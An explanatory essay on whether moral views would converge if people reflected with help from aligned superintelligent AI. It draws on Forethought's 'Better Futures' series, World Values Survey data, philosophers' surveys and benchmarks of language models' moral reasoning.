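# Would people reflecting with the help of aligned AI come to agree about what is good?

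## What would moral convergence be, and why would it matter?

Moral convergence occurs when people who start with different moral views come to share the same ones after reflection. Reflection here means revising one's moral views through more information, argument, experience and time. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether enough reflection would end moral disputes or only sharpen them. The question mattered little in practice while no society could reflect for very long or remake much of the world to suit its conclusions. Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have returned to it because advanced AI could remove both limits.

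The question concerns a favourable future in which humanity has avoided extinction and no AI system has taken control away from people. AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably do what the people they serve intend. They also reason far better than any human, so anyone can ask them for advice and take as long as they like to think it over. Machines do most of the work, and other star systems are within reach. Somebody must then decide how many people there should be, whether minds that run on computers have rights, and who may settle which stars. Alignment does not answer these questions, because an aligned system helps people carry out their intentions, whatever those turn out to be.

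Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote the central recent text on the subject, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), for the research organisation Forethought. They expect future decision-makers to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today, and they ask whether most of those with power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring such a future about.

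### Full and partial convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill call the most hopeful outcome "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", or WAM-convergence. Full convergence is a shorter name for it. It has three parts, and a society could have any two without the third.

Nearly everyone in a society might agree about ethics and live by their beliefs, yet be wrong. Suppose they build digital minds that enjoy a life of service, and nobody, including the minds themselves, sees anything wrong with it. If this kind of servitude is bad even for a mind that enjoys it, which Forethought treats as a real possibility, then the society has made an enormous mistake.

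People might also agree on the right view but fail to act on it. Many people today believe they ought to give more to charity but do not. Similarly, everyone could accept that distant galaxies should hold flourishing lives, while each person kept a few galaxies as a private collection.

Convergence can also be partial, meaning that only a minority with some power reaches the correct view and is moved to act on it. A small group might work out the correct view and spend everything it owns on promoting it, while everybody else pursues comfort, status or a mistaken ideology. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the lower limit for such a minority at about one in a million people, weighted by power. They think it could bargain with others for much of what it values, and they put more hope in this than in full convergence.

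How much it matters who holds power depends on which kind of convergence one expects. If reflection under good conditions led almost anyone to the correct view and made them care about it, the distribution of power would matter much less, because even a dictator would probably reach that view eventually. MacAskill, in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, says he is surprised by how many people he talks to believe something like this, including some who doubt that there are moral truths. If we can realistically hope for only a minority to converge on the correct view, the distribution of power matters a great deal, since a handful of rulers may not include anyone from that minority.

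### Wanting what is best, whatever it is

The motivational part of the definition is more demanding than it looks. Philosophers distinguish two ways of wanting to do good, *de re* and *de dicto*. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to help the poor, fight racism or support a friend, and she believes that these are the best things to do. If she would carry on as before after learning that something else was better, her motivation is *de re*, meaning that she wants to do these particular things whether or not they are best. If she would change course, she is at least partly motivated to promote the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever turns out to be best.

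The two Alices ordinarily behave alike, since both give money to the same causes. They begin to differ when a superintelligent advisor shows each of them a sound argument that her causes are not the best ones. The *de dicto* Alice has a reason to listen, and even to seek out such arguments. The other may follow every step, agree with the conclusion and change nothing. Full convergence requires *de dicto* motivation, because reflection that changes people's beliefs about the good will change their conduct only if they wanted to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Without that motivation, two people who each love a different particular thing can reach identical moral beliefs and still pursue different goals.

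### What "accurate" can mean

Calling a moral view accurate assumes that moral views can be right or wrong, and philosophers disagree about what could make them so. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, much as a rock's age does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. If realism is true, "accurate" has its everyday sense of matching the facts, in this case moral facts, so an entire civilisation could agree on a moral view and be mistaken.

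Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism. The form that matters most here is subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of the person judging. (Many academic philosophers classify subjectivism as a weaker kind of realism, but Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as anti-realist.) In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everyone else comes to share your present preferences. For your neighbour, it would mean that everyone else comes to share hers, and society cannot converge on both where the two of you want different things.

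A more careful subjectivist appeals to the attitudes a person would have after an idealizing procedure, which is a rule for improving present attitudes, for instance by learning all the relevant facts or removing contradictions. Suppose a woman favours filling the galaxy with people, but would want to leave most of it wild if she knew everything relevant and had thought about it for a thousand years. A worldwide consensus in favour of settlement would match what she wants now, but by this standard it would still be inaccurate for her.

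In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the convergence essay, MacAskill (2025) suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can think of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. This keeps the question meaningful for both, though not equally hard. If realism is true, any two people who reach the correct view agree. But for a subjectivist, what is correct for each person depends on the preferences that person would have after ideal reflection, so a consensus can be accurate for everyone only if those preferences happen to coincide.

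These definitions don't guarantee that reflection leads to accurate moral views. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a critical review of the series, objects that Moorhouse and MacAskill assume this connection without arguing for it. Even if there are moral truths and people can find them, the review argues, someone still has to show that people find them by reflecting. The review mentions moral sense theory, roughly the idea that people detect right and wrong by something more like perception than reasoning. If that theory is true, an AI without the moral sense might be a poor guide however well it argued. The objection is fair against a realist but weaker against idealised subjectivism, which defines an accurate view as the result of ideal reflection. A subjectivist still has to say which kind of reflection is ideal.

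### Why near-agreement may not be enough

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even if nearly everyone held roughly the right moral view, the result would probably not be close to the best possible future. Its thesis is that only a narrow range of the futures open to humanity captures most of the value that humanity could achieve.

The thesis depends on a way of measuring value. Its "best feasible future" is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future achieves at least half the value of a best feasible one, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", achieves at least 90%. These fractions are defined by gambles, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if a guarantee of it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

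On this scale, a single disagreement can have very large consequences. Two groups might agree about everything except what makes a life go well. One thinks that only conscious experience counts, and the other that knowledge, friendship and beauty count as well. Today they would support the same hospitals and schools. With advanced technology, the first group might want to fill the world with beings in uninterrupted bliss and little else, which the second could regard as a loss of almost everything worth having. The first group might see the second's world of striving and friendship as a colossal waste of resources.

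Disagreement about scale has the same effect. Some people hold linear values, on which twice the resources bring twice the value, without limit. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On linear values, a society that stayed within the Milky Way would therefore achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, even if its citizens were right about every other question in ethics, provided the other galaxies would not otherwise have been put to very good use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that the more exactly the direction of the future has to be right, the more it matters how much people's values differ, and whether they would still differ slightly after reflection.

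Suppose, as a toy model, that the value of a future is the product of five factors, such as the size of the population, its happiness, its freedom, the variety of its lives and the treatment of digital minds. Each factor is scored from 0 to 1 as a share of its best feasible level. A society that scores 0.7 on every factor gets 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so it loses about five-sixths of the possible value despite doing fairly well on each factor.

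| Scores on the five factors | Average score | Value (product) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on each | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 87% on each | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 98% on each | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 100% on four, 10% on one | 0.82 | 0.10 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a version of the model in which each of the five scores is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future has a value of about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. Even a future better than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48.

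The reliability of these figures depends on the model's assumptions. If the five goods add up instead of multiplying, the society at 70% has a value of 0.7 and is comfortably mostly-great. If the factors rose and fell together instead of varying independently, so that a single draw fixed all five, the average value would be one-sixth, more than five times as high. That possibility is relevant because a society that reflects well on one moral question may well do so on the others. The model also excludes futures worse than extinction. The critical review calls this a major mistake, because humanity could spread suffering wildlife through the universe or neglect the interests of digital minds. The model illustrates how value could be fragile but gives no independent evidence that it is.

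MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will be worth 5–10% as much as the best feasible one. His earlier estimate was below 1%, and he raised it partly because of the prospects for partial convergence and trade. The new figure is a considered guess that sets aside the worst risks of suffering, but it explains why he thinks the subject is important. He calculates that if humanity has an 80% chance of survival and can then expect 10% of the achievable value, raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of not surviving.

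The main reply is that a very good future is much easier to reach than all this suggests. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe this view themselves and call it "easygoing liberalism". An easygoing liberal cares that people get to live the lives they want, and is not too bothered about what they choose. They would be content with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and almost entirely free, with no war, a restored natural world and very little suffering among animals or digital beings. On this view, moral convergence hardly matters, because people can go on disagreeing about ethics for ever so long as they leave one another alone.

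Against this, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an easygoing view is hard to state in a plausible form. It needs values that saturate, meaning that a modest amount of resources satisfies them almost fully, so it needs an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that value is in practice linear in resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how good and bad things are combined. Suppose they are counted separately, each with its own limit, and one star system's worth of good gets more than halfway to the upper limit. By symmetry, one star system's worth of bad gets more than halfway to the lower limit, which would spoil an otherwise perfect civilisation spread over every star it could reach. Subtracting the bad from the good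 before applying the limit does give an easygoing view, but it also implies that a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness and one common-sense utopia around a single star make a mostly-great future, which is hard to believe.

These difficulties are real, but they arise in a framework that includes only views that can rank any two prospects and that obey the standard axioms of expected utility. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the first condition is a very substantive assumption. Their conclusion also has the strange implication that a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that would seem wonderful to almost anyone, though they add that it might still be wrong to choose the gamble on other people's behalf. A reader who is more confident in the worth of common-sense utopia than in the axioms can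 reasonably take this implication as a reason to doubt the axioms.

Moorhouse is less categorical in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* than in print. He lists several coherent views on which a great future is easier to reach, including that of a person who wants only her own corner of the universe to be as she likes it and the rest to be free of anything repugnant. He thinks such views are less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed". He also cautions that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the present world, with real joy, freedom and discovery, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. One commenter grants that the target is narrow but asks why anyone should aim for it when, on the series' own analysis, humanity will probably miss. The commenter would rather improve society's institutions and moral psychology,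 and accept a very good future that is easier to reach.

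## Does moral agreement so far show that people would go on to agree?

Whatever their religion or politics, almost all people want many of the same things, such as health, wealth and some say over their own lives. Many moral disagreements also turn out to be about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because one expects doctors to abuse the law and the other does not. Over the last few centuries, opinion in many countries has moved in the same direction on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the position of women. Forethought points out that most non-democracies now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

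An optimist might conclude that humanity has already moved some way towards moral agreement, and that better-informed people with more time to think would go the rest of the way. This argument works only if moral views really have been converging, and if whatever caused them to converge would still do so when people are vastly richer, can reflect for as long as they like and no longer need to work.

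### Have values been converging?

Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, an international study of representative samples of adults that has run since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to map national cultures on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to "secular-rational" values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put physical and economic security first, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and a wish to take part in decisions. As countries industrialise and then move into a knowledge economy, they generally shift towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

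National values diverged overall between 1981 and 2022, according to an analysis summarised in *World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. This can happen even when all countries move in the same direction, if some move faster than others. The analysis measured the distances between countries' values, using data on 40 questions and 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in the survey more than once. A single factor accounts for 65% of the variation, and it is closely tied to how far people put individual freedom above obedience to the group.

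The gaps between national averages grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and they grew most on questions about tolerance. Between the first and latest waves of interviews, the spread of opinion about whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141%, and the spread on euthanasia rose by 61%. When interviewers first asked which qualities children should learn, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience. In the latest interviews, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

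Some of this divergence could be temporary. Income per head in both Canada and Hong Kong doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap widened by half, but Hong Kong may be following more slowly. Pakistan's growing attachment to obedience is harder to explain this way. On the seven most divisive questions, average attitudes in Asia and Africa hardly changed, while those in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more permissive.

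The divergence also appears among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so it did not come only from new countries joining the survey. It has slowed, however, and those countries grew no further apart between the 2000s and the 2010s. The World Values Survey recruited investigators for an eighth wave in 2024–2026, which may show whether the divergence has stopped.

These figures are a poor guide to what people would think after long reflection, since the respondents only answered an interviewer's questions. They also begin in 1981, long after most countries had abolished slavery and given women the vote, so they leave out the changes that impress optimists most. But they are evidence against the idea that trade, travel and rising wealth are steadily making moral attitudes around the world more alike.

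### Do people who reflect for a living agree?

Apart from experiments on deliberation, the nearest thing to a test of what reflection does is the views of professional philosophers, because they have spent years examining arguments and know the best objections to their own views. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could endorse more than one answer to some questions, and the percentages below include those who only lean towards a view.

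| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What does well-being consist of? | A list of objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, pleasant experience 13% |

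Philosophers largely agree about abortion and the death penalty, but not about the theories meant to explain what is right. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character an act expresses. After more than two thousand years of moral philosophy, about a third of philosophers still support each approach.

Even the agreement on practical questions may partly reflect a shared outlook. In the same survey, 53% favoured socialism and 30% capitalism, so philosophers are not a random sample of political opinion. The profession may also be more divided than its members' private reflections would leave it, because people can make a name in philosophy by attacking an established view.

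Bourget and Chalmers had run a similar survey in 2009, so they could compare the answers of people who took part both times. Most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers take this to confirm that philosophers rarely change their views, although the net changes could also be small because people switched in opposite directions. Either way, the group was not noticeably closer to agreement after eleven more years of thought.

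Specialists in medical ethics are divided as well. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, cites a survey in which half of American bioethicists thought it permissible for clinicians to help patients who want to die, the same proportion as among the public. Most bioethicists opposed paying people for their organs, while half the public favoured it. Expertise seems to go with a different view from the public's on paying for organs, but not with agreement on assisted dying.

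Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, suggests that philosophers can help people make better-informed choices by working out what each moral view commits them to, but that people may still give different weights to each theory's strengths and weaknesses. These weights may be free parameters, points in an ethical view that facts and logic leave open. A few decades of human thought cannot establish whether they really are open or just hard to settle. Philosophers' continued disagreement is therefore modest evidence against convergence, though it does suggest that intelligence and goodwill are not enough to produce agreement quickly.

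### Why today's agreement might not last

People can agree in practice without sharing values, as they often do about health. A hedonist, who thinks a good life consists of pleasant experiences, wants people to be healthy because illness hurts. Someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants also favours health, because sick people can do less of what they want. Both value health only as an instrumental good, which is something useful as a means to other things. Wealth is also an instrumental good.

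Forethought expects this kind of agreement to break down once instrumental goods are plentiful. When everyone is healthy and rich, people have to decide what health and riches are for. Hedonists and their opponents may agree on the first priorities, such as curing the easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, but eventually their priorities would differ. The hedonists might then choose a life of uninterrupted bliss, which would leave a person with hardly any wants to satisfy.

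Philosophers already disagree about a choice of this sort. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether they would enter an "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives a person whatever experiences they like but cuts them off from the real world. Of those who answered, 77% would refuse and 13% would enter. This disagreement has few practical consequences while no such machine exists, but it would matter a great deal in a society that could build one for everybody.

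Some agreement is about what is good or bad in itself, though. Almost everyone thinks agony is bad apart from its effects on other things, and abundance gives people no reason to change their minds about that. Shared values of this kind could help humanity avoid the worst futures, but would still leave much room for disagreement about which good future to choose.

People also have reasons to conform that are unrelated to a view's merits. Someone with very unusual moral opinions risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Outward conformity can later become sincere. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government to stop, the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

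The psychologist Muzafer Sherif produced a similar effect in a laboratory in the 1930s. He showed people a stationary spot of light in a dark room, where it appeared to move. Individuals at first reported very different movements, but they came to agree when they had to give their estimates in front of a group, even though the light had not moved.

If much of today's moral agreement comes from social pressure, some of it may disappear when the pressure does. For example, a community with its own star system and machines that supply everything it needs would have little reason to fear its neighbours' disapproval.

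People may also hold similar views simply because none of them has reflected for long. Forethought pictures moral reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible views, in which people who start close together drift apart. On this picture, people who start with similar views will still be close after a little reflection, whichever direction each takes, so their agreement at that stage is no reason to expect them to agree after much more.

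If two people start from the same view and each takes *n* independent random steps of equal length, they typically end up about √(2*n*) step lengths apart. That is about 14 step lengths after 100 steps each, and about 141 after 10,000. Advanced technology could make the steps both longer and more frequent. Some people might stay mostly the same while others redesign their minds, and different people might rely on AI advisors with different training and personalities.

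This result assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. If at each step both walkers also covered 1% of their remaining distance to a common destination, the typical gap between them would level off at about 10 steps, however long they walked. A pull too weak to notice over a short walk would therefore determine how far apart the walkers end up after a long one. Such a pull might come from moral truths, or from arguments that nearly everyone finds convincing. The random-walk picture is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present closeness, but it doesn't show that people would drift apart.

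### What changed people's minds?

People today got their values from the same history they are judging, so they would probably approve of the result wherever that history had led. They may also overlook changes for the worse. Total utilitarians, who want to maximize the sum of everyone's well-being, might regret the fall in family size. Forethought calculates that if American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

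Few people would want to undo the abolition of slavery on these grounds. But whether such changes continue depends on what caused them, and the possible causes lead to very different forecasts for a world where human labour has no economic value.

The most hopeful explanation for moral agreement so far is that people became better educated and reasoned more clearly. If so, advice from superintelligent AI should speed up moral progress, and the end of paid work would give people more time to reflect.

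Liberal values may instead have spread because the countries that held them happened to win. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. If so, the past spread of liberal values would be no reason to expect the trend to continue, and future values would depend largely on who controlled AI.

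Economic conditions could have favoured liberal values in two ways. First, societies that educate their citizens and leave them free may have grown richer than others because modern economies need skilled and inventive workers. AI would remove that advantage, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have one less reason to respect their freedom. Second, Inglehart argued that people who grow up in security care less about survival and more about running their own lives. If he was right, the abundance that AI creates should make people more liberal, even if nobody needs their labour.

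The last explanation is that globalisation gave countries incentives for moral conformity, because conformity made trade easier and war less likely. These incentives would weaken if automated economies made countries less dependent on one another, although the fear of war might preserve some of the incentive to conform.

The survey data help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. If globalisation strongly rewarded worldwide conformity, values should have converged after 1981, but on balance they moved apart. Neighbouring countries did grow more alike, so the rewards for conformity may be greater within regions. Income also matters, because countries of similar wealth tend to hold similar values. But richer European countries have developed markedly more distinctive values, while analysts find no link between wealth and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa. Inglehart's mechanism therefore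 seems to depend on culture, which makes it a weak basis for predicting worldwide convergence.

### Can people agree for reasons unrelated to truth?

Some philosophers treat moral history as evidence for moral realism. Michael Smith, for example, argues that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, and that the best explanation is that people were discovering moral truths, much as physicists discover physical ones. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, grants for the sake of argument that moral views have converged but denies that truth is needed to explain the convergence. Much of the agreement may have "arational" causes, which work without anyone recognising a good reason.

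People can come to agree on moral views for reasons unrelated to whether those views are correct. A speaker may win people over by eloquence or good looks. A minority living under a more powerful group may lack the means to defend its own customs. Early Islamic states taxed non-Muslims who lived under their protection, which gave them a motive to convert, and later generations could come to hold the new norms sincerely. People may also settle on a shared rule because they need one, as a football team needs a single colour of shirt but has no reason to think blue is the correct colour. Scientists are open to some of these influences too, but they mostly agree about which observations would settle a dispute, whereas people with deep moral disagreements share no comparable method.

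Realists reply that such causes might explain why one society changed its mind about one practice, but not why opinion shifted in the same direction on so many practices. Michael Huemer lists slavery, torture, colonisation and the exclusion of women from voting, all of which lost support across much of the world. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if each change had a separate, accidental cause.

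Hassan answers that a single cause that doesn't involve reasoning could produce the whole pattern. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that norms survive better when they fit human emotions, so a rule against cruelty might spread to many places simply because cruelty upsets people. Friedrich Nietzsche traced the ideal of equality to the resentment of the weak, whom it protects from the strong. If the ideal serves that purpose, people could go on extending it to new groups without discovering any moral facts.

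Hassan overstates the case in concluding that convergence cannot by itself be evidence for realism, and that the mere possibility of explanations like Nietzsche's defeats the realist's argument. Suppose convergence had an 80% chance of occurring if realism is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Someone who began 50% confident in realism should then become about 57% confident, so convergence would be weak evidence for realism. To judge how weak, we need to know how likely the arational causes were to produce the changes that occurred, which is a question for historians.

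Abolition is the most promising case for the view that arguments mattered. Britain pressed many other countries to give up the slave trade, so conformity explains much of how abolition spread, but it doesn't explain why the British turned against their own profitable trade. British campaigners spent about twenty years publishing testimony and petitioning Parliament before it banned the trade in 1807, and they appealed to beliefs about cruelty and human dignity that many of their readers already held. The philosopher David Brink adds that when people have changed their minds about practices like slavery after informed reflection, they have almost always gone from approving to disapproving. If power and fashion alone explained these changes, we would expect more of them to have gone the other way.

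Abolition does not show that arguments work equally well on every moral question. Enslaved people campaigned against slavery by publishing their life stories, and they also rebelled. Workers and women later organised and protested on their own behalf. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise or protest. Digital minds that enjoy serving would see no reason to protest, and people who are never born cannot object. Forethought expects many of the most important moral questions of the future to concern beings like these, so whatever ended slavery may not be enough to resolve them.

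## Which disagreements could a superintelligent advisor remove?

People disagree about moral questions for different reasons, and good advice would help with some of these more than others. The disagreement may come from different factual beliefs, a mistake in reasoning, different interests, or different basic values, meaning that people care about different things for their own sake. Forethought describes an optimist's argument that if most moral disagreement comes from factual beliefs and "transparent" errors, which people recognise as errors once someone points them out, then most people might come to agree as AI cleared these up.

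### Euthanasia with perfect advice

Suppose a country is debating whether to let doctors end the lives of terminally ill patients who ask to die. Everyone can consult a superintelligent advisor that is honest and never gets a fact wrong.

Some opponents of assisted dying expect relatives to pressure the sick, or hospitals to neglect the dying once a cheaper option exists. The advisor could forecast how often such abuse would happen under a given law, and could help draft a law that made it very rare. People who objected only to the abuse would then have no reason to object.

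Other people would find that their beliefs conflict. One voter thinks patients may refuse any treatment because their lives are their own, and also that nobody may choose when to die. The advisor points out that a patient who has a ventilator switched off often does choose when to die. The voter admits that she can't keep both beliefs as she stated them, but logic alone doesn't determine which one she should change. She could accept euthanasia, restrict the right to refuse treatment, or distinguish between killing patients and letting an illness take its course. Another voter with the same contradiction could resolve it differently, so correcting an error can leave two people further apart.

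Disagreements that come from self-interest are harder to remove. A son who hopes to inherit may favour a law allowing assisted dying, and the owner of a nursing home that charges by the week may oppose it, though both argue in terms of dignity. The advisor could expose their motives or suggest a way to compensate the loser. But they would still want different things, and an aligned AI working for either of them would help that person get what they want.

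Suppose two people disagree about assisted dying even though they accept every forecast, hold consistent views and have nothing to gain. One thinks that a competent adult's wish to die is enough to justify helping them die. The other thinks that it is wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, even at that person's request. The advisor could show each of them what their view implies in cases they had never considered, and this might change someone's mind. If it didn't, no fact or rule of logic mentioned so far would show that either was wrong. American bioethicists know the evidence on assisted dying well and are still divided, which suggests that much of the dispute is about values.

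It is hard to say how much moral disagreement is like this, because people often adopt factual beliefs that suit their values. Someone who opposes euthanasia on religious grounds may readily believe that abuse is common. If an accurate forecast showed that abuse would be rare, she would lose one of her arguments but still oppose euthanasia.

The treatment of digital minds would be harder still for an advisor, because the central question of fact is also a philosophical one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question "conceptual" if nobody has access to the right answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. One of their examples is whether GPT-5 is conscious. Two advisors could agree on every detail of how a program works and still disagree about whether it feels anything.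 Even if they settled that, the program's owners would still have a great deal of money at stake in how it is treated. People who agreed that the program was conscious and happy could also disagree about whether it is wrong to design a mind that enjoys serving.

### Are humans just bad at philosophy?

In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Forethought quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that the human brain is poorly suited to philosophy. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, which only just manage the activity at all. If he is right, we should expect philosophers to disagree whether or not their questions have answers, so the long deadlock between ethical theories is only weak evidence that ethical questions have none.

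Bostrom's point weakens the evidence against convergence, but it isn't evidence that more capable thinkers would agree. Two flawless mathematicians who start from different axioms will prove different theorems, and extra intelligence only helps each of them prove more. Realists and subjectivists disagree about whether ethics is like the long division or like the choice of axioms, and we can't settle that by observing how humans perform.

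AI would also let people do far more thinking. Forethought expects that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought, from different starting points and with different ways of reflecting. People could then run something close to an experiment on whether these reflections converge. The woman who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person could have her advisor simulate a thousand versions of her thinking about euthanasia. The advisor could vary, one at a time, the order in which she meets the arguments, how far she trusts her intuitions over simple theories, and the moral views she begins with.

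If the order in which she heard the arguments changed her conclusion, she would learn that her view was partly an accident. If 990 of the simulated versions of her reached the same conclusion from many starting points, and simulations of her opponents reached it too, that would be strong evidence of convergence on this question. If the simulations of each side kept ending with the views they started with, the two sides probably differ in their basic values.

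These results could mislead her, however. If a single AI system produced all the simulations, a bias in that system could push every version of her in the same direction. She would also have to decide which ways of reflecting to trust. If one version gave up her religion after 10,000 years, she could not tell from the simulation whether that version had corrected a mistake or lost something important.

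### Advisors that disagree

People may consult different advisors. Forethought compares them to politicians, who choose advisors who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, rather than whether it is wrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, makes a similar point by asking what Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, tells Musk about philosophical questions.

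Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* why designers cannot easily avoid this problem. An AI assistant that tells people what is right needs a moral theory, and people disagree about which theory to give it. An assistant that applies each user's own principles avoids that choice, but it risks becoming an echo chamber. Its designers could exclude terrible principles, such as maximising the suffering of others, but deciding where to draw the line is itself a moral judgment. Galatolo and colleagues prefer an assistant that sets out the relevant considerations and its reasoning, and leaves the decision to the user. When they tested popular open models in this role, the models were persistently weak at abductive moral reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible interpretation of a situation when the premises don't guarantee any one conclusion.

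Training AI to reason well about ethics is difficult because there is no answer key. Companies have improved models' mathematics and programming by letting them attempt many problems and rewarding answers that a computer can verify, but a computer can't check the answer to an ethical question such as whether consent makes killing permissible.

Cooper and colleagues try to avoid this problem by evaluating arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is relevant or confused. The researchers collected 951 critiques of philosophical and political positions and rated them by hand for qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity. They asked AI models to rate the same critiques and measured how often the models put them in the wrong order, giving worse mistakes more weight. Random guessing had an error of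 0.173. GPT-5 did best with 0.080, followed by o3-pro with 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.090.

Some of the models' mistakes were elementary. The premises of one argument in the collection are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

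Letting models "think" at length before they answered made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn this kind of thinking mainly from mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. But they ranked the models by comparing them with one researcher's ratings, so the ranking partly measures agreement with her.

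### How well do language models reason about ethics?

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues created *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a list of points that philosophers thought a good answer should cover. Leading models covered only about 60–75% of these points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote open-ended answers. When Zhu and Lazar had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%.

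This is good evidence that the models know which considerations are relevant. But the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini, so listing considerations may be easy. Weighing them is harder, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method cannot test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasoning. They also raised the models' average score on the original test from 70.9 to 89.3 by having AI models rewrite 44% of the philosophers' criteria in more general terms. The new criteria follow the benchmark's instructions more closely but are also easier to satisfy.

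In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether four models stick to their verdicts. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked the models who was at fault, then asked again after changing how the story was told or how they put the question. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

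| Model | Same prompt repeated | Trivial edits | Different point of view | Explanation before verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 |

Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, made little difference beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. But retelling the same events from a different point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts, and so did asking for the explanation before the verdict, though the second result comes from only 100 stories. Models designed to reason at length were not much steadier. Across o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, 19.4% of verdicts changed with the prompt's format.

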